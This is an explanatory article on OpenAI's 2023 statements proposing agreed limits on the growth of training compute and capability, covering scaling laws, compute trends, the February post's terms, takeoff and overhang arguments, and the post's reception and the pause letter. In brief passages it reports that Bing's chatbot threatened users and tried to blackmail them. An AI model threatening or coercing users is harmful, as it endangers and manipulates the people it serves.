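# OpenAI's 2023 statements proposing agreed limits on the growth of frontier AI

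## Training compute, its growth and OpenAI's position at the start of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI suggested twice that the leading AI developers might agree to limit how fast the technology grows. On 24 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, published "Planning for AGI and beyond", which suggested limiting growth in the computing power used to create new models. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as people in all areas.) On 22 May Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published "Governance of superintelligence", which suggested a similar limit on growth in the models' capability. Neither post gave a figure for the limit. In November 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject with proposals for shared limits.

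### What training compute measures

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds text through the function, checks how well it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The count doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs.

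A rule of thumb for the total comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper written largely at OpenAI. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the model, and about four more to work out the corrections. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, the compute C is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of its training text as 300 billion tokens. These figures imply that training took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

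Developers kept increasing training compute because the returns were predictable. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss, the average error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, over more than six orders of magnitude. With the exponent they measured, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. The curve is only an observed regularity, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem. But before spending the money, a company could get some idea of how far the loss would fall.

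People often convert loss into perplexity, the same measurement on another scale (loss is the logarithm of perplexity). A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### How fast the largest training runs were growing

The best published estimate of growth in training compute available in February 2023 came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in step with improvements in chips, and about every six months after that. The paper also identified a separate group of very large models, built by big companies from late 2015, whose training compute started far above that of other systems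 and doubled about every ten months.

In 2018 two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, had studied 15 systems and found much faster growth, with compute doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting a single line through what they took to be two trends. But their own line for the largest models rests on only 16 systems, and they conceded that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

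Later data suggest that it partly was. Epoch AI, a research institute that has continued this work, repeated the analysis with three times as many models. It found that the training compute of frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at release, had grown about 4.2-fold per year since 2018.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's analysis of 2018 | 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11.5-fold |
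| Sevilla and colleagues | ordinary milestone models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | largest models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | frontier models, 2018 to May 2024 | about 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |

Training compute for OpenAI's own models grew at the faster end of this range. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seventy times as much as GPT-3 less than three years earlier, or growth of about 4.5-fold a year. The pace has held since then, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers increased compute by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Because the chips improved, costs rose more slowly than compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*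 (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety, so all the figures for these come from outsiders. Other companies have been no more open. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30, and that nobody has published even a rough estimate for almost any leading model of the past year. Anyone enforcing a limit on compute would first have to get developers to disclose how much they use.

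### Better methods, idle chips and takeoff

Models improve through algorithmic progress as well as added compute, as researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Less than a year before OpenAI's February post, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, published a good example. They suspected that the field was building its models too large and training them on too little text. Following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. After training more than 400 models, the DeepMind team concluded that both should grow equally, each to a little over three times its size.

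DeepMind then tested the idea on a full-sized model. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's successor, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and other companies' larger models across a wide range of tests. This improvement would not have counted against a limit on training compute.

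Researchers combine both kinds of improvement in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁴. The multiplier is hard to pin down because some methods bring substantial gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*: a technique might save about 10% at a small scale and give a fourfold gain at a scale a hundred thousand times larger. Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to increases in scale.

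A compute overhang exists when the world has much more computing hardware than the largest training runs use, so someone could suddenly train a far bigger model. Epoch AI offers 2010 to 2018 as a possible case. Experiments were small relative to the machines available, and once developers saw that scaling worked, they could expand their training runs very quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. A limit on training could itself create an overhang. If developers held back their training runs while factories kept making chips, unused capacity would build up, and anyone who broke the agreement or waited for it to end could use it.

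People's fears about such a jump depend on their view of takeoff, the passage from the first AI of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. The usual mechanism is feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes three possible worlds on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. With no takeoff, feedback has little effect and progress stays steady. In a slow takeoff, early systems help a little and later ones help a lot, so progress speeds up gradually. In a fast takeoff, the change comes suddenly. Even a slow takeoff could be fast compared with the pace of legislation.

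OpenAI preferred a slow takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander guessed at how compute figured in that preference. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next set, and other people will notice the order. A new method requires no such purchase. So if researchers find most of the easy improvements early, further progress has to wait for hardware, which arrives slowly and visibly. Alexander doubted that this justified moving at full speed in the meantime, but it does explain how a company could want to build quickly now and still talk about slowing down later.

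### Limits on growth and fixed thresholds

Most rules that mention training compute impose a duty or ban above a fixed threshold, set in FLOP or by level of capability. OpenAI's two suggestions concerned the rate of growth instead. A fixed threshold applies at the same point however slowly a developer reaches it, while a limit on the rate of growth lets a developer reach any level given enough time.

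A compute growth limit is an agreed maximum on how fast the compute used to create new models may rise, for example twofold a year. A capability growth limit caps how much more capable the best systems may become in a year, regardless of the resources used. It would therefore cover a model like Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with about the same training compute, as well as a larger version of Gopher. Neither limit sets a final ceiling, and both would mainly constrain the frontier, meaning the most capable systems of the day and the few developers that build them. Independent review, which OpenAI raised alongside the compute limit, is a separate measure in which people from outside the company examine a system, either when it is finished or while it is still being planned.

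The idea that governments might steer AI through its hardware predates 2023. A small group of researchers had already pointed out that chips are physical goods that officials can count and trace, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy.

### OpenAI before the February statement

OpenAI was worried about a race to build AGI long before it had much to sell. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

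This promise fell well short of a limit on growth, since it bound only one company, late in the race, and only if someone else was ahead. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Astral Codex Ten called the clause a great start but asked who would judge the odds, decide what counted as AGI, and pick the projects that deserved help. The Charter did not answer these questions. The promise is missing from the principles Altman set out in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods of working with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

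In a February 2023 post, Altman cited the promise, which still stood, as one of the things that kept OpenAI's incentives sound, along with a cap on shareholders' earnings and a governing nonprofit that could override commercial interests. Those interests had become considerable by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it was immediately popular. In January Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars. In February it launched a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, built on OpenAI's technology, and within days users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot threatened them.

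Astral Codex Ten observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, had all produced comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. With a lead that short, a developer that slowed down alone could expect the others to pass it, which is one argument for an agreement.

At the start of 2023, OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 but not yet released it. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and people on a waiting list did not get access until March, as the survey *ChatGPT* (2023) records. On the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on an early version all along. OpenAI had therefore already made the nearly seventyfold increase in compute over GPT-3 when Altman wrote about slowing the growth of later models.

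## The February 2023 statement: independent review and slower growth of compute

Altman used most of the February statement to explain why OpenAI was building AGI, why it released models to the public at each step, and how its corporate structure was supposed to keep its incentives sound. Near the start, he wrote that the potential benefits of AGI were so great that OpenAI did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". The suggestions about audits, reviews and compute are in a single four-sentence paragraph at the end of a part headed "The short term".

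### Five suggestions in four sentences

Altman thought it important that "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and promised more detail later that year. "At some point", he wrote, it may be important to get independent review before training starts, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast the "compute used for creating new models" grows. He asked for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or withdraw one already in use. He also wanted major governments to have "insight about training runs above a certain scale".

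| Suggestion | Who would act | When | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | "efforts like ours" | before each release | "we think it's important" |
| Independent review | not stated | before training "future systems" | "at some point, it may be important" |
| Compute growth limit | "the most advanced efforts" | not stated | "at some point, it may be important" |
| Public standards | any "AGI effort" would follow them; no author named | on stopping a run, or releasing or withdrawing a model | "we think" they "are important" |
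| Government insight | "major world governments" | for runs above an unstated size | "we think it's important" |

In February 2023, OpenAI considered audits, standards and government insight important, and thought that independent review and a limit on compute growth might become important later. Of these measures, only the last two could have held a developer back before it began training a model.

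An auditor can test a finished model before its release, but a reviewer who comes in before training can judge only a plan: the size of the run, the data, the safeguards, and the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do. Scaling curves help to forecast a model's average error, but they don't show which new abilities the model will have. Altman did not say who the reviewers would be, who would pay them, or whether they could refuse permission.

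The statement gave governments a modest role. They were to have "insight" into large training runs, meaning information, which alone would not let them stop a run. The phrase "above a certain scale" describes a fixed threshold but gives no number. Governments had no part in the proposed limit on compute growth, which developers were to agree on among themselves.

### Terms missing from the compute limit

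The compute suggestion left nearly all the terms of an agreement unspecified, including the permitted rate of growth. Training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year, so a limit of fivefold a year would have changed little, while a limit of twofold would have slowed growth drastically.

The baseline for measuring growth matters almost as much. Suppose training compute may double each year, the leader's largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP and a rival's took 10²⁴. If each developer measures growth from its own last model, the rival may use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP next year, and the leader stays ten times ahead while both grow at the permitted rate. If everyone measures from the largest run by any developer, the rival may use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year, a twentyfold increase. The frontier doubles in both cases, but the first rule protects whoever is ahead when the agreement starts. OpenAI had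 already trained GPT-4, so its competitors would have had good reason to care which rule it meant.

Altman's term for the parties, "the most advanced efforts", could cover both companies and government projects. It leaves open what happens when a developer just outside the group catches up. An agreement that binds only the leaders gives everyone else a chance to overtake them, so it would need a way to add newcomers.

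The statement said only that limits on the growth of compute might be needed "at some point". OpenAI's earlier Charter had at least given an example of when its promise to stop competing would take effect. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI's attitude to that of an oil company that plans to handle climate change superbly at some indefinite future date.

Altman also did not say who would verify compliance, although two of his other suggestions could have helped. Reviewers who examined a training plan would learn how much compute the developer intended to use, and governments with insight into large runs could compare that plan with what happened. He did not connect either suggestion to the limit, and he did not mention a penalty for breaking it. Without a penalty, the main deterrent to cheating would be the prospect that other developers would abandon the agreement too.

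### What counts as "compute used for creating new models"

Even with all those terms settled, the parties would have had to decide which compute to count. Before the final training run, a developer's researchers try out ideas in smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. All of this is arguably compute used for creating new models, but people who talk about the compute behind a model often mean only the final training run.

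In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. They estimate that final runs also took a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both of which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These figures are from after the February statement, and OpenAI's proportions may have been different in early 2023.

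If the limit covered only final runs, it would have excluded about nine tenths of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, including spending on experiments to find better methods. A developer that had reached its limit could spend the money it saved on more experiments and keep improving its models through algorithmic progress.

Counting all research compute would close that gap but create another. A developer that uses a tenth of its research compute on final runs could raise the share to half. Those runs would then be five times larger and produce a much bigger model, while total compute stayed the same and within the limit. The real room for such a jump is probably smaller, because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of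 spending.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each model or to all of a developer's models together. A limit for each model would allow a company to train several at once, each at the maximum size, while a combined limit would force it to choose between them.

Early coverage made the suggestion even vaguer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* put Altman's call for government insight in the headline and reported the compute clause as "growth limits for AI models", which could mean limits on compute, parameter count or capabilities. Three months later, OpenAI itself moved from suggesting limits on the growth of compute to suggesting limits on the growth of capability.

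### Gradual release and a slower takeoff

Altman gave no reason for the compute limit where he mentioned it, but other parts of the statement supply some. One is OpenAI's belief that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. If people encounter each system while it is still fairly weak, they can learn what it does well and badly, the economy can adjust, and governments have time to put rules in place. Altman also hoped developers would face fewer situations in which they have only one chance to get something right.

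OpenAI's main way of making the transition gradual was to release models often. Frequent releases divide progress into smaller steps, but they don't slow it down, and commercial success can speed it up. Altman acknowledged this risk when he listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. A limit on compute growth would instead target the underlying pace of progress. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, an essay on a March 2023 podcast interview, asks why OpenAI did not wait two or three years between ChatGPT and GPT-4 if it wanted to give the world time to adapt.

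Altman argued most directly for slowing down in the last part of the statement, on the long term. He thought that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly fast, and he expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it began slowly. OpenAI therefore believed that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that coordination among developers to slow down "at critical junctures will likely be important". Altman added that even if researchers did not need the extra time to solve the technical problems, society might need it to adapt.

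Altman wrote that slowing down together at critical junctures "will likely be important", but only that limiting the growth of compute "may be important". OpenAI was apparently more confident that developers would have to slow down together than that limiting compute was the way to do it. The two passages are in different parts of the statement, and Altman did not link them. A growth limit is also an awkward way to handle a critical juncture, because it slows development year after year, whereas the passage about junctures suggests slowing down at particular moments of danger.

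Altman did not explain what would count as a critical juncture, but the surrounding sentences suggest the point at which AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI. The meaning of "compute used for creating new models" would matter most then, because progress could come largely from better methods, which a limit on final training runs would not restrict. Researchers, human or AI, would still need compute to test those methods, so a limit that included experiments could slow them down. How much it slowed them would depend on how many experiments each new idea requires.

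### What the footnotes add

The statement discusses compute itself mostly in two footnotes, which some copies omit. The first is attached to the sentence rejecting a permanent halt. In that footnote, Altman listed several "gifts", or ways events had turned out better than OpenAI had expected. One was that building AGI would apparently take so much compute that "the world will know who is working on it". Another was that AGI now seemed less likely to emerge from competing programs evolving in ways that nobody could really observe.

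In the second footnote Altman gave examples of how OpenAI's plans had gone wrong. OpenAI had not expected scaling to matter as much as it did. When it realised its mistake, it concluded that it could never raise enough money as a nonprofit, and it created a new structure. It had therefore reorganised itself largely to pay for compute, whose growth it now suggested limiting.

Together the footnotes make compute look like the natural thing to limit. If AGI requires enormous amounts of compute, only a few developers can afford to try building it, and they will find it hard to hide. That settles the first practical question for any agreement, which is who needs to take part. But it is much harder to know how much compute each large model took than who is building it, and outside estimates are far too rough to enforce a limit of, say, twofold growth a year.

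In the first footnote, Altman also discussed the timing of AGI. It could arrive soon or far in the future (short or long timelines), and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. He wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to them "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to produce a slow takeoff, because there would be less compute overhang. A slow takeoff would give people more time to work out safety by experiment and to adapt.

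OpenAI stated this assumption in a footnote and also worked from it. In the March interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Sam Altman*), Altman called a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and said OpenAI had optimised the company to have the greatest impact in that world. He added that he was very afraid of fast takeoffs and thought a slow one would be harder to achieve if AGI took longer to arrive.

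The argument about overhang is roughly that factories make more and better chips each year, so the timing of AGI affects how quickly its successors can follow. If developers build AGI soon, they will probably need nearly all the compute they can get, and its successors will have to wait for new hardware. If they build it decades later, the world may have far more computing power than the first AGI needs, and much larger systems could follow almost at once.

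The footnote's argument assumes that developers were already close to the limit of available compute, but in early 2023 they were not. Governments and the largest companies could have paid for much bigger training runs than anyone had attempted, and the leading models' compute has kept growing rapidly since then. If AGI had been built in 2023, compute could still have grown a great deal afterward. The argument works better if developers use up most of the compute they can buy before anyone builds AGI.

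### Whether a limit would have added to the overhang

The footnote is in tension with the compute growth limit, because the limit could itself create an overhang. Suppose the largest possible training run grows fourfold a year and the agreement allows only twofold growth. After three years, developers could in principle train a model with 64 times the original compute, but the agreement would permit only eight times. If the agreement then collapsed, the largest run could grow another eightfold as soon as someone assembled the chips.

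A complete halt for the same three years would leave room for a 64-fold jump. If the overhang argument is right, limiting growth is therefore a better way to slow down than pausing, because at least some of the new capacity goes into use each year. Developers who expected the limit to last would also order fewer chips for training. But they would still buy chips to run their existing models for customers, and they could switch many of those to training if the agreement broke down.

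The phrase "at some point" fits this reasoning. OpenAI could use the available compute now, while models were relatively weak, and slow down nearer to AGI, when extra time would be worth more. If moving fast removes a year of preparation today and adds six months during takeoff, each of the later months has to be at least twice as useful as an earlier one to make up for the loss. That may well be true, since researchers would have much more capable systems to study by then. But delaying the limit does not remove the overhang problem. Unless the agreement also slowed chip production, a late limit would leave chips idle just when a sudden jump in capabilities would be most dangerous.

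Altman's other claim, that shorter timelines make coordination easier, supports the opposite conclusion. He did not explain the claim, and the journalist Garrison Lovely called it "far from obvious" in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. The most likely reason is that only a handful of companies, all of them Western, were at the frontier in early 2023, and more would join them over time. If so, waiting makes an agreement harder to reach, because each newcomer adds to the difficulty. It would have been sensible to negotiate the limit early, while there were few parties, and to settle in advance what would bring it into force, but OpenAI did not propose negotiations or any such condition.

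Altman's later plans to expand chip production made the argument even harder to defend, because someone worried about a surplus of compute has little reason to want chips made faster. The title of Lovely's piece suggests he thought the plans undercut the strategy described in the footnote.

### The reviewers and the drafts

At the end of the statement, Altman thanked ten people by name, along with the OpenAI team, for reviewing drafts. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board. Brad Smith was president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Kevin Scott was its chief technology officer. Brian Chesky ran the home-rental company Airbnb, and Holden Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Paul Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team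 later became the independent organisation METR.

The remaining three were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at DeepMind; and Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Anthropic and DeepMind would have been obvious parties to any limit on compute growth, so it is notable that someone from each saw a draft of the statement. Their review does not show that either company had discussed such an agreement with OpenAI, or that any of the reviewers agreed with the statement.

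Soares had major disagreements with the draft. In *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he set passages from it beside his comments and the published text, leaving out some of the draft wording at Altman's request. He had told Altman that the sentence about a slower takeoff and "critical junctures" sounded nice in principle, but that he did not expect continuous deployment to slow a takeoff much. OpenAI published that sentence unchanged, along with the one stating a preference for a gradual transition over a sudden one.

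Other passages about caution did change. In the draft, OpenAI promised to "significantly change our plans" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Soares found this too vague and asked Altman to spell it out. In the published version, OpenAI promised to change its plans "around continuous deployment", which is clearer but narrower because it covers only the release of models. A company could stop releasing models and still train larger ones.

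One addition moved somewhat further toward Soares's view that work on capabilities was running far ahead of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Soares had written that if progress in capabilities stopped at once, there would be many years' worth of alignment work left to catch up on. The published text adds a sentence at that point saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Slower growth in compute would be one way to raise this ratio, although Altman did not mention it there. Altman also softened the case for frequent releases. The draft claimed they were needed to "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get it right, and he changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the final version.

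Altman's change to the draft's passage on the Charter is harder to interpret because Soares did not reproduce the statement Altman cut. It was next to the sentence about assisting other projects instead of racing them, and it might have strengthened that promise or qualified it.

The comparison includes only the passages on which Soares commented, and the paragraph about audits and compute is not among them. It may have been in Altman's draft without drawing a comment from Soares, or Altman may have added it later, on his own initiative or at another reviewer's suggestion. Only the published wording is available. In October 2025 OpenAI put a notice at the top of the page warning that the post's information about the company's structure was out of date. The notice, preserved in a copy at Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, does not mention the suggestions about review or compute.

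## How the February statement was received, and the open letter that quoted it

In the weeks after the February statement, most people who wrote about it argued over whether OpenAI was sincere or whether AGI was a serious subject. Few paid attention to the sentence about compute. It became widely known a month later, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, quoted it in an open letter calling for a pause.

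### An oil company's promise

The most detailed response was Scott Alexander's, on Astral Codex Ten. He compared the statement to a hypothetical promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists recommend once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased at first, but would then wonder whether climate change becomes a threat at a single, easily noticed point, whether that point is still in the future, and whether the company will carry on as usual until then. Alexander also worried that bias could lead even an honest oil company to keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes, because it can keep selling oil in the meantime.

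He raised the obvious objection himself, which is that every half degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI may do none until it reaches a certain level of ability. GPT-3 hurt nobody, so by this argument it would be fine to build chatbots now and start worrying later.

OpenAI's critics answer that even harmless chatbots shorten the time left to prepare for dangerous AI. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence in 2031, whereas a year earlier they had expected it around 2043. If researchers have to learn to control AI before then, their remaining time had fallen from twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and nobody can say how much of the change was OpenAI's doing, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a measure of the harm. But if the argument is right, rapid growth in training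 compute does harm long before any model is dangerous, and a limit would be worth having early.

### Three arguments for building quickly now

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, so he reconstructed it from debates he had heard. He came up with three arguments for moving fast now and slowing down later.

The race argument depends on the assumption that researchers learn more about dangerous AI from advanced systems than from weak ones. A careful developer that is two years ahead of its careless rivals can give up that lead at any time by slowing down. If it waits until just before dangerous systems arrive, researchers get two extra years to study how to stop AI from inventing weapons, which is worth much more than two extra years now to study how to stop chatbots from saying offensive things.

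Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and others had then caught up with OpenAI. A few months after OpenAI released its image generator, DALL-E, small startups had products of their own. He thought the research had simply moved everyone forward together.

The race argument is also a weak explanation for why OpenAI wanted to postpone a compute limit, because it is about a developer that slows down alone. Under an agreement, the developer's rivals slow down too, so it keeps its lead, at least over the other parties. A company could therefore accept the race argument and still want to agree on a limit immediately.

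The compute argument is about how long AI takes to go from somewhat smarter than people to far smarter. Alexander used IQs of 200 and 1,000 as shorthand for these two levels. People could probably cope with an IQ 200 system, learn from it and perhaps get its help with alignment research, so they should want that stage to last. It will last longer if further progress requires new hardware than if the system can find easy improvements that researchers have missed and reach IQ 1,000 unnoticed.

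This works only if good ideas start to run out. If they don't, fast research brings dangerous systems closer without making hardware the bottleneck. Still, the argument is a reason to think a compute limit would be most effective when compute is what developers lack most.

The fire alarm argument is about politics. Bing's chatbot had tried to blackmail users, and people had treated it as a joke. Alexander supposed that a stronger system would eventually do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone. Governments would then act, and rival laboratories might agree to a truce. He thought it would be much better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, and that developing AI faster at the time might lengthen that interval.

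Of the three, this is the best reason for delaying a compute agreement, because developers that would refuse to sign today might sign after a disaster. But it means waiting for someone to get hurt, and Alexander was not confident that governments would then respond sensibly. They might ignore the crisis or make it worse. Companies that had raced for years might use their lead to sell products instead of making them safer.

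All three arguments involve losing a lot of time now to gain a little more later, which is worthwhile only if the later time is far more valuable. The alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to were not convinced that it was. They said they were already busy with existing models and would prefer to understand those before the next generation arrived. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

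### Welcome and suspicion

Alexander also considered that OpenAI might be an ordinary company issuing a pleasant statement to deflect criticism. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had also written well about doing good, was a recent warning to people in his circle. He still thought they should welcome the statement. OpenAI had volunteered what looked like commitments, and he thought the sensible response was to thank the company, help it carry them out, and hold it to them.

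Alexander guessed that the passage on audits referred to ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. In what he called total guesswork, he also suggested that Microsoft had put a rough version of GPT-4 into Bing without the necessary safety work, that the resulting embarrassment had made OpenAI receptive, and that safety researchers had seized their chance. Microsoft soon confirmed the part about GPT-4, but the rest remained a guess. If he was right about ARC Evals, a candidate to carry out the audits already existed, but he suggested no equivalent for the compute limit.

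Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #2* (2023), an issue of his AI newsletter, was harsher about OpenAI's plan but reached a similar verdict. He called the statement a pleasant surprise and a step forward, but thought it showed a fundamental lack of respect for the underlying problems. He also thought that OpenAI still intended to continue at full speed and that its main safety strategy would not work.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk discuss it, one commenter put the paragraph on audits and compute first among the parts they found especially clear and useful, but did not examine its suggestions further. Another called the statement "cheap words" but better than silence, because they thought it was valuable for the head of an AI company to discuss existential risk openly. This commenter was willing to believe that shorter timelines might make coordination easier, but only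 if developers were really trying to coordinate. The commenter thought ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination harder.

Other commenters debated OpenAI's claim that shorter timelines mean less compute overhang, given that developers still had plenty of room to increase compute. One thought Altman must be comparing continued work with a halt. If everyone stopped for ten years, this commenter reasoned, chips might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

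Soares doubted that continuous deployment would smooth the transition, because he expected sharp jumps in capability however a company scheduled its releases. Continuous deployment also looked to him like an excuse to keep doing the enjoyable work of making models more capable. He praised several of the cautious passages and hoped that publishing them would make OpenAI more likely to act on them. But OpenAI's actions were what mattered to him in the end, and he did not think it was on course to follow through.

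If Soares is right about sharp jumps, it's dangerous to wait for a sign before limiting compute. Developers would need time to negotiate an agreement, and they might have very little left after the first clear sign.

### Critics who rejected talk of AGI

Much of the press coverage dealt instead with the complaint that OpenAI was presenting speculation about AGI as a serious plan. VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* called the statement a "manifesto-of-sorts" and rewrote parts of it in the style of the Book of Isaiah to bring out what it considered a prophetic tone. Its practical objection was that there was no agreed definition of AGI, no agreement on whether it was near, and no measure that would show whether anyone had built it.

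Futurism's *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI* reported that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called AGI a "sci-fi marketing ploy" and expected AI to improve steadily, with no magic moment when it becomes AGI. Vice's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not to Be* quoted a tweet in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru complained that OpenAI could not even keep to a single definition on its own website.

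Gebru and Giansiracusa did not believe the danger that worried Alexander was close, if it was real at all. Yet their objection is also a problem for the sentence about limiting compute. If AGI has no clear boundary, nobody can say how near it is, and developers who want to delay a limit can always argue that "some point" has not arrived.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, denied that OpenAI's systems were a step towards AGI and asked why the company thought it was in a position to decide what "benefits all of humanity". She wanted it to address harms that were already happening, such as invasions of privacy, the theft of creative work and the large-scale reproduction of biases. Limiting the growth of future models would not address these harms, because existing models would remain in use.

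VentureBeat, Futurism and Vice all omitted OpenAI's suggestions about audits, independent review and compute. Vice also reported that Altman had argued AI development should never be stopped, when he had actually rejected stopping it *forever* and had said that developers would probably need to slow down together. The Decoder did report both the review before training and the growth limit, though briefly and without comment.

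### "That point is now"

OpenAI's sentence on review and compute growth reached a far larger audience through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Institute quoted the sentence in full and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The letter is dated 22 March, less than four weeks after the February statement and eight days after the release of GPT-4.

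The open letter called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

Early signatories included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

The Institute agreed with a stronger claim than OpenAI had made, since OpenAI had said only that limits "may be important". It also demanded a different kind of measure. Instead of slower growth, it wanted a six-month halt to any growth beyond a fixed threshold set by one company's product.

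Over a single year, a six-month pause and a limit of twofold growth a year might have had much the same effect. The compute used for frontier models was growing about 4.2-fold a year, or roughly twofold in six months. If developers paused for six months and then returned to their usual pace without trying to catch up, the largest training run at the end of the year would be about twice its original size, the same as under the limit. By the end of the second year, it would be about 8.6 times its original size with the pause and four times with the limit.

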